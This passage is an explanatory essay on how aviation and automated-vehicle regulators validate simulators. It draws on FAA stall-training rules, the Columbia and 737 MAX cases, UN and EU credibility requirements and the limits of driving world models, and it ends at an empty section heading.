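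CAE, a simulator manufacturer, objected to the fixed figure of 10° because pilots reduce the angle of attack as soon as they start to recover. The NTSB supported a wide range and cited the 2009 crash of Colgan Air flight 3407. The aircraft stalled at about 14°, and its stick pusher activated at about 17.5°. The angle reached about 27°, which is about 13° beyond the stall but only about 10° beyond the point where the pusher activated.

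The FAA kept the 10° requirement. It pointed out that the Colgan aircraft reached its highest angle only after the pilot had repeatedly fought the pusher, about 30 seconds after first responding wrongly to the stall warning. In training, an instructor should have stopped the exercise long before then. The model must cover a few seconds of wrong responses so that it does not end abruptly while the trainee is still making a mistake.

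This reasoning is sound for training but does not work well for a safety test. A tester who stops a simulated drive because the model has run out of data does not find out whether the car would have crashed. The last second before a possible impact determines the result, and it may well be the part of the drive least like any recording.

### Three regions of confidence

A simulator's validation envelope is the range of conditions in which there is evidence that it matches the aircraft. The FAA divides this envelope by the source of the data, using a scheme from an industry training guide.

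| Region | Basis for the model | Confidence that the simulator responds like the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Validated by flight test | Comparison with the real aircraft in flight | High |
| Wind tunnel or analytical | Wind-tunnel tests or other reliable predictions, usually by the manufacturer | Moderate |
| Extrapolated | For example, a continued straight line or the last known value held constant | Low |

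The first region covers more than the individual test points, because the FAA counts a whole part of the aerodynamic model as validated if engineers have fitted that part to flight-test results. Upset training should stay within the first two regions. The FAA calls the data in the third a "best guess", although it accepts that a very short excursion there may be fairly realistic.

Airlines for America, a trade association, told the FAA that existing data appeared to be good enough for upset training. The FAA rejected this as unsupported because, in most cases, the companies that supplied the aerodynamic data had never told simulator operators where the validated regions ended. Without knowing those limits, an airline could hardly tell whether its exercises stayed within them. Operators now have to obtain the validated envelope and check their training manoeuvres against it.

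### What analysis and expert pilots can supply

Up to the stall, the simulator must give the warning signs of the specific aircraft type, and flight data remain the preferred reference. Past the point where the pilot should recognise the stall, the FAA sets no strict tolerances. Instead, the airline must submit a statement explaining the source of the model's data, the methods used to build it, and the range of angles over which it is valid. The model must include the stall characteristics that apply to that aircraft, such as weaker controls, unexpected rolling and apparent randomness.

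The simulator must be "sufficiently exemplar" of the aircraft for pilots to complete the training successfully. The FAA gives the example of an aircraft that typically rolls 10° left or 20° right in a stall. The simulator must roll, but either roll is acceptable, because the pilot has to learn to reduce the angle of attack before correcting a roll in either direction.

Dassault Aviation, a French manufacturer, objected that an extrapolated model might behave very differently from the real aircraft. FlightSafety, a training company, asked whether it would be released from liability if a model based on engineering judgement proved inadequate. The FAA said it had no authority to grant such a release. It defended the method by noting that simulators already rely on engineering judgement in many other areas. It argued that this had worked because their builders used "known physical principles"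 to extrapolate from flight-tested conditions to those that had not been flight-tested.

The FAA also had some experimental support. A 2014 study by its researcher Jeffery Schroeder and colleagues involved about 700 simulator stalls over five weeks. The FAA concluded from it that models developed by analysis could support stall training effectively if an expert pilot evaluated them thoroughly. For training, the FAA did not need evidence that such a model could predict how a particular aircraft would behave in a particular stall, and the study does not provide it.

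The expert pilot must have stalled and recovered an aircraft covered by the same type rating (the licence endorsement for a group of similar aircraft). Experience in another simulator does not count, even if that simulator is qualified for stalls. Otherwise, the pilot might approve one model because it resembled another, when nobody who approved either had stalled the real aircraft. If an airline cannot reasonably find a suitable pilot, for example because the aircraft is long out of production, it can ask the FAA to accept another method.

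The FAA applied the requirements to simulators already in service through FSTD Directive 2. The directive relaxed some of the measured tests because the flight data for older aircraft might not exist. These simulators need measured comparisons only for wings-level stalls in the climb and on the approach or landing. An expert pilot may instead judge stalls at high altitude and stalls in turns. If the available data support only some manoeuvres, the FAA can restrict the qualification to those.

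An airline can also decide not to qualify its simulator for full stalls. The FAA's *FSTD Evaluation and Qualification for Full Stall Training Tasks* (2018) explains that pilots may then use it to practise the approach to a stall but not a full stall, and that its Statement of Qualification must clearly show this limit.

### The right effect from the wrong cause

The rules on icing address a less obvious problem, which is that some older simulators represented ice on the wings only by making the aircraft heavier. The added weight reproduced some effects of ice, making the simulated aircraft sluggish and raising its stall speed. But ice also changes the wing's shape, and an iced wing may stall at an angle of attack well below the one that triggers the stall warning. A pilot trained on such a simulator could therefore expect a warning that would not come in time.

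The FAA now requires icing models to reproduce the aerodynamic effects of ice. The builder can base them on flight tests, the manufacturer's engineering simulation or other established methods. For at least one icing model, the airline must also run the same manoeuvre with and without ice to show that the expected differences appear. This comparison, like a match with an engineering simulator, checks only that the builder has installed the model correctly.

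One commenter worried that simulator builders would exaggerate the effects to satisfy the new rule. Ice in a modern jet engine often produces very subtle signs, which pilots who had practised with dramatic ones might overlook. The FAA replied that it did not want operators to add effects unrepresentative of the aircraft. Developers of driving simulators could easily make the same mistake, because an impressive-looking generated storm may interfere with a camera or lidar quite differently from a real one.

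### What the instructor sees

During upset training, the instructor needs to know whether the simulator is still inside its validation envelope. The usual display plots angle of attack against sideslip, the angle at which the air arrives from one side. Lines mark the regions of confidence, and a moving point shows the simulated aircraft's current angles. The wing behaves differently when the flaps are extended, so the FAA requires boundaries for at least flaps up and flaps down.

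The instructor must also be able to see the trainee's control inputs and the aircraft's operating limits. A recovery can look successful to the instructor even if the trainee has pushed the rudder pedals hard enough to damage a real aircraft. The FAA suggests that better information of this kind might have let instructors identify and correct the aggressive technique seen in the American Airlines accident.

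A stall may last only a few seconds, so an instructor has no time to click through several pages. The FAA therefore expects the instructor's display to show several quantities at once and to indicate clearly when one exceeds its limit. The FAA's circular on upset training also lists better instructor training on the limitations of simulation among its core principles.

The display shows whether the model has supporting data at the current angles, but it doesn't show errors that depend on something else, such as a fault in the icing model. It still lets the instructor discount what the simulator does outside its envelope. The authority approves a model with a known gap and makes that gap visible to the instructor, who has to interpret the result.

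### New aircraft without a full set of data

Interim qualification, the temporary approval for simulators of new aircraft, also relies on predictions. The manufacturer must describe how it made them, and the airline must apply for full qualification within 12 months of the final data's release, unless the FAA decides otherwise. The FAA thus accepts the predictions temporarily because it expects measurements to confirm or correct them.

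Powered-lift aircraft, which include many of the proposed electric air taxis, take off and land vertically but fly on wings for much of the journey. For these aircraft, section 60.1 of the FAA's current Part 60 refers applicants to separate requirements in Part 194. Where no dedicated standard exists, the eCFR's *Qualification of powered-lift FSTDs* lets the FAA use the appropriate parts of its aeroplane and helicopter standards, or other criteria that provide an equivalent level of safety. The agency normally has to publish the proposed criteria for comment.

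Borrowing existing tests is a sensible way to begin when a new type of vehicle has no rules of its own, but it works best where the new aircraft behaves like an old one. A powered-lift aircraft hovers somewhat like a helicopter and cruises somewhat like an aeroplane, and the borrowed tests are likely to be least adequate for the transition between the two. An authority that assembled rules for world models from existing simulator standards would have to look for similar gaps.

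### Crater and the loss of Columbia

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers tried to work out how serious the damage was, using tools that included Crater, a formula for estimating how deeply debris would penetrate the shuttle's heat-shielding tiles.

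The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described the analysis in its August 2003 report. Engineers had calibrated Crater with projectiles of about 3 cubic inches. They estimated that the foam could be as large as 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times the size of those projectiles. The Board's best estimate was about 400 times. Crater was largely a fit to test results, so there was little reason to expect it to be accurate for an impact on that scale.

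In some cases, Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles. The engineers discounted this, partly because Crater had overestimated damage before and partly because it ignored a denser layer at the bottom of each tile. The first argument would have been fair for small debris, but applying it to the foam meant assuming that both the formula and its tendency to overestimate held beyond the test data.

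The foam had actually hit the carbon panels along the front edge of the wing. The engineers had a separate method for these panels, based on tests with ice, which indicated that debris could break through at impact angles above 15°. In one of their scenarios the foam struck a panel at 21°, but they judged that the panel would survive because foam is less dense than ice. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. In July, investigators fired a piece of foam at a similar panel and made a hole about 16 by 17 inches across.

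The engineers knew they were outside their test data and said so in their presentation to managers. But the warning was near the bottom of a slide whose title described the estimate as conservative based on the test data. Defining the limits of the data helps little if the people making the decision don't notice that the analysis has gone beyond them.

### The 737 MAX simulators

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a false angle-of-attack reading triggered an automatic system called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Pilots could cut power to the tail's motor and turn a wheel to move the tail by hand, but at high speed the force of the air could make the wheel extremely difficult to turn.

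In May 2019, The New York Times reported that Boeing's simulator software had failed to reproduce this difficulty. Boeing acknowledged that the software could not reproduce certain flight conditions and said it had made corrections.

Crater failed because engineers used it far from its test data. The wheel is a different case, because engineers have long known how to calculate the force of air on an aircraft's tail. But known physics improves a simulator only if its builders include it and someone checks it in the conditions where pilots will need it.

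In September 2019, the NTSB described another gap in the simulations Boeing had used to assess the safety of MCAS. These simulations tested how pilots responded when the tail moved without a command. They did not include the faulty sensor reading that could cause the movement, so they left out the alarms that reading would set off. The crews in the accidents had to deal with the alarms and the movement together.

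Those simulations may have calculated the aircraft's motion correctly and still given Boeing too favourable a result. A simulated safety test of an automated vehicle could mislead in the same way. If a tester simulates a burst tyre by pulling the car to one side but keeps the camera images steady, the driving software might pass without having to cope with the shaking it would face on a real road.

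### Simulation as evidence about the aircraft itself

NASA wrote a standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, in response to the Columbia investigation. It issued the first full version in 2008 and revision B in 2024. The standard applies to simulations that inform important decisions, so its purpose is closer to vehicle safety testing than to pilot training.

The standard requires engineers to document a model's limits of operation, the range of conditions in which the evidence supports its use. If they use the model outside those limits, they must attach an explicit warning to the results. They must also tell the decision-maker how uncertain the results are, or that they have no estimate. A credibility scale helps them summarise the evidence, with separate ratings for factors such as how well the model has matched reality, where its input data came from, and how much its results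 change when the assumptions do.

NASA does not prohibit extrapolation, and its standard would probably not have stopped engineers from using Crater. But it would have required them to report the difference in size as a prominent warning alongside the result. The warning might not have changed the managers' decision, but it would have given them a much better chance of seeing how weak the evidence was.

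European researchers have examined when simulation could replace some of the flights needed to certify a helicopter. The Politecnico di Milano led their EU-funded project, Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation. Simulation is attractive for manoeuvres that can endanger a test crew, such as landing after an engine failure.

The project's guidance separates the domain of validation, where engineers have compared the model with test data, from the domain of prediction, where they want to use its results. If the domain of prediction lies outside the domain of validation, the manufacturer has to justify the extrapolation and account for the added uncertainty. The evidence needed also depends on how heavily the safety case relies on the simulation. A manufacturer needs less evidence if it uses the model only to choose which test flights to make than if it wants the model to replace them.

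Suppose a manufacturer has tested a helicopter at sea level and at 6,000 feet, and wants to use simulation for 10,000 feet. The air is thinner there, but the rotor equations include air density, so engineers can calculate its effect. They would also have to show that no new physical effects appear between 6,000 and 10,000 feet. If the rotor blades began to stall at 9,000 feet, a close match between simulation and flight tests at the two lower altitudes would be weak evidence that the simulation was accurate at 10,000.

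### When is it reasonable to go beyond the data?

The best argument for the FAA's approach to upsets is that engineers know the structure of the equations. The aerodynamic forces on an aircraft depend heavily on its angle of attack and sideslip, and hardly at all on its orientation relative to the ground. A simulator can therefore be accurate in a steep bank that no test pilot flew, as long as those two angles stay within the measured range. The FAA similarly dropped some repeated tests at different weights because engineers already understand how weight and balance affect the aerodynamic model.

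Flight tests often reach the stall, and wind-tunnel tests can continue beyond it, so a model that extends another 10° is usually still fairly close to measured data. The Columbia engineers had no comparable data for a piece of foam hundreds of times larger than their test projectiles. In upset training, an instructor can also see when the simulator has left the region that its data support.

A driving world model has no equivalent of the graph with two angles. Nobody has found a short list of quantities that determines whether a new scene is close enough to the recorded ones for the model's response to be reliable. Researchers have methods for detecting inputs unlike a neural network's training data, but unfamiliar images are only part of the problem. The recordings may cover a street well and still contain little or no evidence of what happens when the car swerves, because the human drivers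 rarely did.

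## What do the rules for automated vehicles already demand of a simulator?

Regulators of automated vehicles require the manufacturer to document its simulator, compare it with real tests and justify relying on it for a particular purpose. They have not written a list of tests and tolerances like the FAA's. The European Union has had such a requirement since 2022, and two new UN texts will spread the approach much more widely. The approach suits a simulator that engineers have assembled from separate parts, because they can describe and check each one. It suits a world model less well, because a single network may replace most of those parts.

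### The legal position in December 2026

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules come in two versions because countries approve vehicles differently. UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) falls under a 1958 agreement, under which a government authority approves each type of vehicle and other member countries accept that approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 agreement that also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. China, the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan developed GTR 26 together, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

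R185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027, though not in any country that has objected.

GTR 26 doesn't bind manufacturers until a country brings it into national law. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, explains that each country in the 1998 agreement should start a procedure for adopting some or all of the text. A country that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, and one of the proposed chapters covers "advanced testing methodologies". But according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes documents on vehicle regulation, the public can comment on the list of topics until July 2027, so NHTSA probably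 won't publish final guidance soon.

For now, then, a developer is most likely to face a formal examination of its simulator in the EU.

### What R185 and GTR 26 require

Both texts require the manufacturer to have a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling hazards. The manufacturer must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The evidence comes from simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. The manufacturer must also keep monitoring its vehicles after they enter service.

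The rules call a virtual test environment a "toolchain". The engineer Elliot London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, summarises what the draft of January 2026 required manufacturers to document:

- what each toolchain is for, and its limitations
- the assumptions behind it and the sources of uncertainty
- estimates of numerical error
- the results of validation tests, with an explanation of any difference between simulation and reality

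The draft set no minimum level of realism. A manufacturer can use a crude simulator for a low-risk question but needs a better one when a serious safety decision depends on the result. London works for rFpro, which sells physics-based simulation software, and unsurprisingly takes the rule to favour "physically grounded" simulation. But his own summary suggests that the rule is neutral about the technology.

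Shortly before the vote, a proposed amendment added paragraph 5.2.1.8.1. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises it as a duty to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. A developer that uses an engineered simulator for braking and a world model for camera images might therefore have to document a separate scope for each, and could not use the engineered simulator's good record as evidence for the world model.

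This duty resembles the FAA's requirement to find out where an aerodynamic model's validated region ends. But a developer could comply with the paragraph and still describe the wrong limits. For example, a world model's stated scope might be "urban roads in daylight, up to 50 km/h", which doesn't exclude the swerves missing from the recordings.

The draft lets regulators judge for themselves whether a manufacturer's simulator and its results are suitable, and demand demonstrations, audits or more tests, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Under one proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, an assessor could identify situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and ask for tests of them, or vary the starting conditions of tests the manufacturer had already run.

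Varying the tests is a good way to catch a simulator that works only in the cases its developer chose. But if a tester moves a pedestrian's starting position by a metre, a world model can easily produce a new rollout, and there may be no reference data to show whether that rollout is right.

The authority can also run its own confirmatory tests of the vehicle. According to a European Commission paper of April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, these may be virtual if they stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. Virtual tests could save a lot of time, but if the authority uses the developer's world model, the tests will reproduce any error in that model. They would confirm that the developer reported its results honestly but add little evidence that those results hold on a real road.

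Regulators are still working out how to apply these rules. In a September 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, British officials pointed to requirements in R185 that have no matching assessment instructions, and to assessment instructions that have no matching requirement. A separate guidance document is meant to help, and its draft covers how to judge a simulator's credibility (GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026)). WP.29 may adopt the guidance in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026)), about two months after R185 is due to take effect.

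### The European credibility assessment

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles that stay within a predefined area, travel between fixed points or park themselves. According to its preamble, authorities need criteria for assessing a manufacturer's validation results, particularly those from virtual toolchains. The Commission has since amended the regulation, but the 2022 text shows how the method works.

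Part 4 of Annex III sets out the credibility assessment, which examines whether the simulation's results can be trusted for their intended use. It covers the simulator's capabilities, its accuracy, the soundness of its data and algorithms, its users' skills, and its suitability for the vehicle's operational design domain. The depth of the assessment depends on how much harm an error could cause and how heavily the safety argument relies on the simulator.

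The table lists some of the evidence that the manufacturer must supply, and how developers of the two kinds of simulator could respond.

| Required evidence | Engineered simulator | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data came from and how good they are | Measurements of tyres, brakes and sensors | A very large collection of video, some of it unrelated to driving |
| Correct code and small numerical errors | Comparisons with problems that have exact solutions | Checks that the network runs as designed, but no exact solution for a street scene |
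| Which inputs affect the result most | Repeated runs with, for example, different tyre grip | Repeated runs with different actions or prompts, but often no setting for tyre grip |
| Agreement with physical tests | Comparisons for each model and for the whole simulator | Mainly comparisons for the whole simulator |
| Uncertainty in the result | Estimates for each input, carried through the calculation | Estimates based on differences between generated and recorded drives |

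The last row can change a verdict, because the manufacturer has to add a safety margin that reflects the uncertainty. Consider again the car travelling at 15 metres per second towards a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. Suppose that a conventional model calculates the braking, while a world model generates the camera images. If the driving software takes 0.5 seconds to respond and the car then slows by 6 metres per second every second, its stopping distance is

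15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 26.25 metres.

The simulated car stops with 3.75 metres to spare, but the engineers aren't certain of the inputs. The real brakes might take another tenth of a second to engage and might slow the car by only 5.5 metres per second every second. The stopping distance would then be 29.5 metres, and the car would still narrowly pass. The generated images might also be slightly too clear, so that the software recognises the pedestrian a tenth of a second earlier than it would with a real camera. Allowing for this as well increases the stopping distance to 31 metres, and the car hits the pedestrian. To cover all three uncertainties, the manufacturer would need a margin of about 4.7 metres in the simulation, rather than 3.75.

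Engineers can measure the brakes on a test track, but they will find it harder to measure how much earlier the software recognises a generated pedestrian than a real one, because they need real and generated images of the same event. If they leave this uncertainty out, the calculation will be wrong even though it looks careful.

The regulation doesn't specify how closely the simulator must match reality. The manufacturer chooses the measures of agreement and the thresholds, and explains them to the assessor. The assessor can test the complete simulator and, if its results don't match the physical tests well enough, ask the manufacturer to repeat the simulated tests, the physical ones or both. A European assessor may first have to decide whether the manufacturer's proposed limit is reasonable, whereas an FAA evaluator starts with a limit of, say, 3 knots.

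*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) gives authorities official guidance, including a technical appendix on the credibility of virtual toolchains. From October 2022, the Dutch vehicle authority, the Commission's research centre and Siemens tried out each step of the assessment on automated valet parking. This was a sensible first case because the vehicle moves slowly in a confined space, but regulators can learn little from it about how well the procedure would work for a world model of a busy junction.

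UN Regulation No. 171 applies a similar assessment to systems that steer and control speed while a human driver remains responsible. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets out its principles for virtual toolchains in Annex 5, next to an annex on physical tests. The main difference is that if a simulator wrongly passes a driver-assistance system, the driver may still notice the danger and brake. A car without a driver has no such backup, so the same simulator error is more serious.

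### ISO/PAS 34506 and the missing component

Neither the EU regulation nor R185 fully specifies how to show that a simulator is credible. In October 2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a voluntary method, ISO/PAS 34506. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue more quickly than a full international standard.

The method qualifies a virtual test environment at three levels: its performance, how its builders developed it, and how people use it. It grew out of research funded by Transport Canada, the Canadian transport ministry, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick and Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada led the work.

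A simulator could do well at one level and badly at another. It might match a set of track tests closely, but if its builders keep poor records, nobody can be sure that next month's version is the same simulator. Or testers might use a well-built simulator for driving in snow when its builders validated it only for dry roads. The FAA also looks beyond performance, since an airline needs a quality system and separate approval for its training course. ISO covers all of these issues in one scheme.

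Meeting the specification can support an application under R185, but the manufacturer must still satisfy the regulation itself.

The specification has an important gap for world models. According to the scope ISO published while preparing it, the document covers complete environments, including closed-loop ones, but not the validation of individual simulation models "such as sensor or vehicle dynamics models".

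For an engineered simulator, this division of labour is reasonable. The company that supplies a radar model can test it against a real radar and document the results, and the company that builds the whole simulator can rely on that document. For example, TechWorks' *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026) describes the documentation for one sensor model and expects the suppliers of all other parts of the toolchain to produce similar documentation.

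But a world model may generate the pedestrian's movements, the light on the road and the noise in the camera image all at once, so there is no separate camera model to validate. One could argue that the network is an individual model, which would put it outside the specification, or that it is nearly the whole environment, which would put it inside. The second reading seems more useful, because otherwise the most important part of the simulator would go unassessed. Even then, the assessor would lack the evidence that normally comes from testing the parts.

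An assessor needs that evidence because errors in different parts of the simulator can cancel out. In an invented example, a pedestrian is visible for 2 seconds before reaching the car's path, and the car needs 1.5 seconds to brake once the software recognises the danger. The simulator's images are too clear, so the software always recognises the pedestrian in 0.1 seconds, but its pedestrians step out too late, so they are visible for only 1.7 seconds.

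| | Time visible | Time to recognise | Time left to brake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software, real road | 2.0 s | 0.4 s | 1.6 s | No collision |
| Old software, simulator | 1.7 s | 0.1 s | 1.6 s | No collision |
| New software, real road | 2.0 s | 0.9 s | 1.1 s | Collision |
| New software, simulator | 1.7 s | 0.1 s | 1.6 s | No collision |

With the old software, the simulator's result is within a tenth of a second of the result on the real road, and an assessor who looked only at the overall result would be impressed. The new software is worse at recognising pedestrians in real images, but it passes because the simulator's images are clear enough to hide the problem. Separate checks of the simulator's images and its pedestrians' timing would have exposed both faults before anyone tested the new software.

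Developers can still attempt such checks by measuring objects in the generated video. They can also use the world model for fewer tasks. If a conventional program controls the pedestrians and the world model only draws them, an assessor can examine the two parts separately, but the developer loses some of the realistic, varied behaviour that makes a world model attractive.

Daniel Quirke of Wayve, which builds world models including GAIA-2, told Highways News that he hoped the specification would develop to cover the latest advances in simulation methods. He did not name world models, but his remark suggests that at least one contributor thinks the current version is incomplete.

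### China's more detailed standards

China helped lead the drafting of GTR 26 but is also writing its own mandatory standards. According to Xinhua, the industry ministry said in June 2026 that these would build on GTR 26 and set more detailed technical requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that a Chinese delegate had told a UN working party much the same in January. A Level 3 system drives by itself but may ask a person to take over, while a Level 4 system doesn't need a person to take over within its operational design domain.

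In its statement, the ministry doesn't explain what the standards will require of a simulator. In 2025 the China Road Traffic Safety Association drafted a standard for using simulation to test whether automated vehicles obey traffic rules, including how to judge the results. The draft is an association standard, not a mandatory national one, and it refers to a national standard on simulation testing that did not yet have a number.

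A simulator doesn't need to be very accurate to test whether a car obeys traffic rules. For a red light, it needs to show a recognisable light and roughly correct motion. But whether a car hits a cyclist or narrowly misses may depend on a few centimetres. If China does set fixed requirements for simulators, it would make sense for them to differ between these uses.

### Do the rules mention generative models?

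Neither the EU's 2022 regulation nor the published summaries of the UN texts and their draft guidance mention generative models, although a summary could omit such a detail. All of them describe simulation in general terms, so a manufacturer can presumably submit results from a world model if the model meets the same requirements as any other simulator.

Regulators have paid more attention to AI in the vehicle than to AI in the simulator. In October 2026 Japan proposed a review of how the rules apply to "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting sensor data to choosing what to do. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposal, Japan is concerned about hidden reasoning, results that are hard to reproduce, and accidents whose causes investigators cannot trace. All these concerns apply equally to a world model used as a simulator, so an investigator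 trying to explain a false pass might have to work out what both the vehicle's AI and the simulator's AI did.

The Netherlands has suggested regulating AI through the manufacturer's own procedures for managing data, testing models and controlling changes. According to the same index, this would avoid product-specific AI tests and re-approving each model update. That would be convenient for companies that update their models often, but for simulators it would be close to the opposite of the FAA's rule on retesting after a modification. A retrained world model would still need to be tested, because good procedures make it more likely to work but can't show that it does.

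The UN approach may spread to other vehicle rules before regulators have settled these questions. They are discussing whether manufacturers could replace physical tests with virtual ones in other UN regulations, and Britain and the European Commission have put forward a proposal based on R185. A workshop report posted on GlobalAutoRegs lists levels of credibility, the treatment of uncertainty and the size of safety margins as unresolved issues, and also mentions the qualifications that authorities and testing bodies would need. A separate reference document on AI is due in June 2027.

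### Fixed tolerances or case-by-case judgement?

When the UN working group presented its draft rules in March 2026, its Japanese co-chair explained that they rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (session report, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs). This emphasis is the clearest difference from the FAA's rules, and there are good reasons for it.

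One reason not to set a fixed tolerance is that automated vehicles do very different jobs. A parking system that moves at walking pace and a lorry on a motorway do not need the same accuracy from a simulator. Even for one vehicle, any fixed tolerance would be too strict for easy tests or too loose for near misses.

Regulators also don't yet know which numerical limits to set. London notes that a simulator's accuracy depends heavily on how engineers configure it, which makes products hard to compare. An industry group is still trying to agree on standard measures of simulation quality. If regulators had set limits in 2026, they would probably have chosen measures that suited engineered simulators, and developers would have tuned their products to meet them. In its comments, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supported the draft's emphasis on performance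 over prescription.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car manufacturers in the United States, supported adopting GTR 26 but complained that its simulation section was "extremely prescriptive", in places even covering the qualifications of individual staff. It also objected that the section gave no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation. Both complaints can be true, because a manufacturer may have to produce a great deal of paperwork without knowing what result would satisfy the authority.

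The lack of a benchmark is a particular problem in the United States, where federal safety standards have to be objective and measurable so that manufacturers can certify their own vehicles. A manufacturer can't certify that its simulator is "credible" in the same way unless the term is defined by numerical criteria it can measure, such as a simulated stopping distance within 5% of the real one.

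Under R185 the authority decides whether to accept a simulator, but two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. This matters because countries accept each other's approvals. In January, Switzerland asked whether the draft's requirements on an authority's competence also applied to authorities that receive an approval from abroad. Britain replied that they applied only to the authority granting it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A manufacturer might therefore look for the authority most likely to accept its simulator, and other countries would have to accept that authority's judgement.

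Case-by-case assessment also requires more judgment from the assessor, who has to decide whether the developer chose the right comparisons, how much the remaining uncertainty matters, and whether the safety case relies too heavily on the world model. The developer will usually know far more about all of these things. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation doubted that outside testers would have the technical capacity to assess automated vehicles across the full range of real situations. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but it may well be right.

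Monitoring in service is supposed to catch what the approval process misses. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that this arrangement in the EU regulation never resolves the uncertainty during type approval and continues the experiment on public roads, with the public as its subjects. The criticism is a little harsh, since no amount of testing before release could remove all uncertainty, and aviation authorities also keep monitoring aircraft after certification. But monitoring works best for problems that occur often. If software that fails in a very rare situation is approved because of an error in the simulator, monitoring may not reveal the failure until someone has died.

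As a compromise, regulators could standardise the procedure without setting every tolerance. They could specify a common set of comparisons between simulation and real driving, require every developer to report the results in the same format, and make developers commit to a tolerance for each use before they run the tests. An authority could still accept a looser tolerance for a parking system than for a motorway lorry, but it would have to give its reasons, and authorities in other countries could check those reasons against the same measurements.

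## What can a world model be compared with when the simulated event never happened?

Comparing a simulation with reality requires a recording of the same event. In aviation, a test pilot can usually produce one by flying the manoeuvre in the real aircraft. Testers of automated vehicles often have no such recording. If the software under test swerves where the human driver braked, the recording of the human's drive shows only what happened after the braking.

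When the simulated event never happened, testers can compare the world model's output with several substitutes, including replayed drives and physics simulators. They can use these to check a good deal of what the model generates, but none provides much evidence about how other people would respond to something the car never did.

### One drive, one outcome

*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a car approaching a junction as a red car comes out of a side street. If the driver had accelerated instead, the red car should still appear in the camera footage, because it was coming anyway. But a world model that receives only the new action and the frames from before the red car appeared may generate an empty side street.

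The model samples from p(Y | H, a′), where Y is the video, H is the history up to the moment of choice and a′ is the alternative action. Answering a question about this particular drive requires p(Yₐ′ | H, F), where Yₐ′ is the video that would have followed a′ and F is the rest of the recording. The model is not given F, which contains the red car.

Real driving can't show what would have happened if the car had acted differently, so the researchers used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that can run the same world twice with different actions. Direct predictions from two world models failed to match the reruns. The match improved substantially when the researchers took the surfaces visible in the rest of the recording, calculated where they would appear from the car's new position, and had the world model fill in what remained.

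Many safety tests don't need to reproduce one particular drive. A developer who wants to know whether the software copes with cars emerging from side streets can use any realistic car, but an investigator who asks whether new software would have prevented a particular crash needs to simulate that crash. In validation, one mismatch with the recording doesn't prove that the model is wrong, because an empty side street may be a reasonable continuation of the early frames.

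### The action-coverage gap

A world model learns the probability of the next observation given the current observation and action. It learns this only from examples of human driving, and the software under test may choose actions those examples don't cover. Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap. It is a problem in off-policy evaluation, which means judging one way of acting from data gathered under another.

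Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres per second. The developer has 1,000 recordings of such events, and in every one the driver braked in a straight line. The software under test does not react for one second, which leaves the pedestrian 15 metres away. The car can no longer stop in time, so the software swerves and has one second to move the car 2 metres sideways.

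A car that accelerates sideways at a steady rate a moves ½at² metres in t seconds. The developer might end up with either of these world models:

| | Braking (1,000 recordings) | Swerving (no recordings) |
|---|---|---|
| World model 1 | Matches the recordings | Sideways acceleration of 6 m/s²: the car moves 3 metres and misses the pedestrian |
| World model 2 | Matches the recordings | Sideways acceleration of 3 m/s²: the car moves 1.5 metres and hits the pedestrian |

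The recordings give no reason to prefer either model. Keeping 100 of the drives out of training and checking the models against them doesn't help, because the drivers in those 100 brake too.

Even with a few recorded swerves to learn from, the model might still predict the results of swerving wrongly. Suppose 20 of the drivers did swerve, each after checking the mirror and seeing that the next lane was empty. If the training video comes from a forward-facing camera, it doesn't show what they saw in the mirror, and the model learns only that swerves end well. If the next lane is actually occupied 40% of the time, software that swerves without checking would hit something in about 40% of real cases and in almost none of the simulated ones.

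Zhang and colleagues explain that observing an action is equivalent to imposing it only if the driver's choice carries no extra information about the world. Cameras facing in every direction would remove most of the error in this example, but the driver may also have made eye contact with the pedestrian, which the cameras might not capture.

### What the equations add

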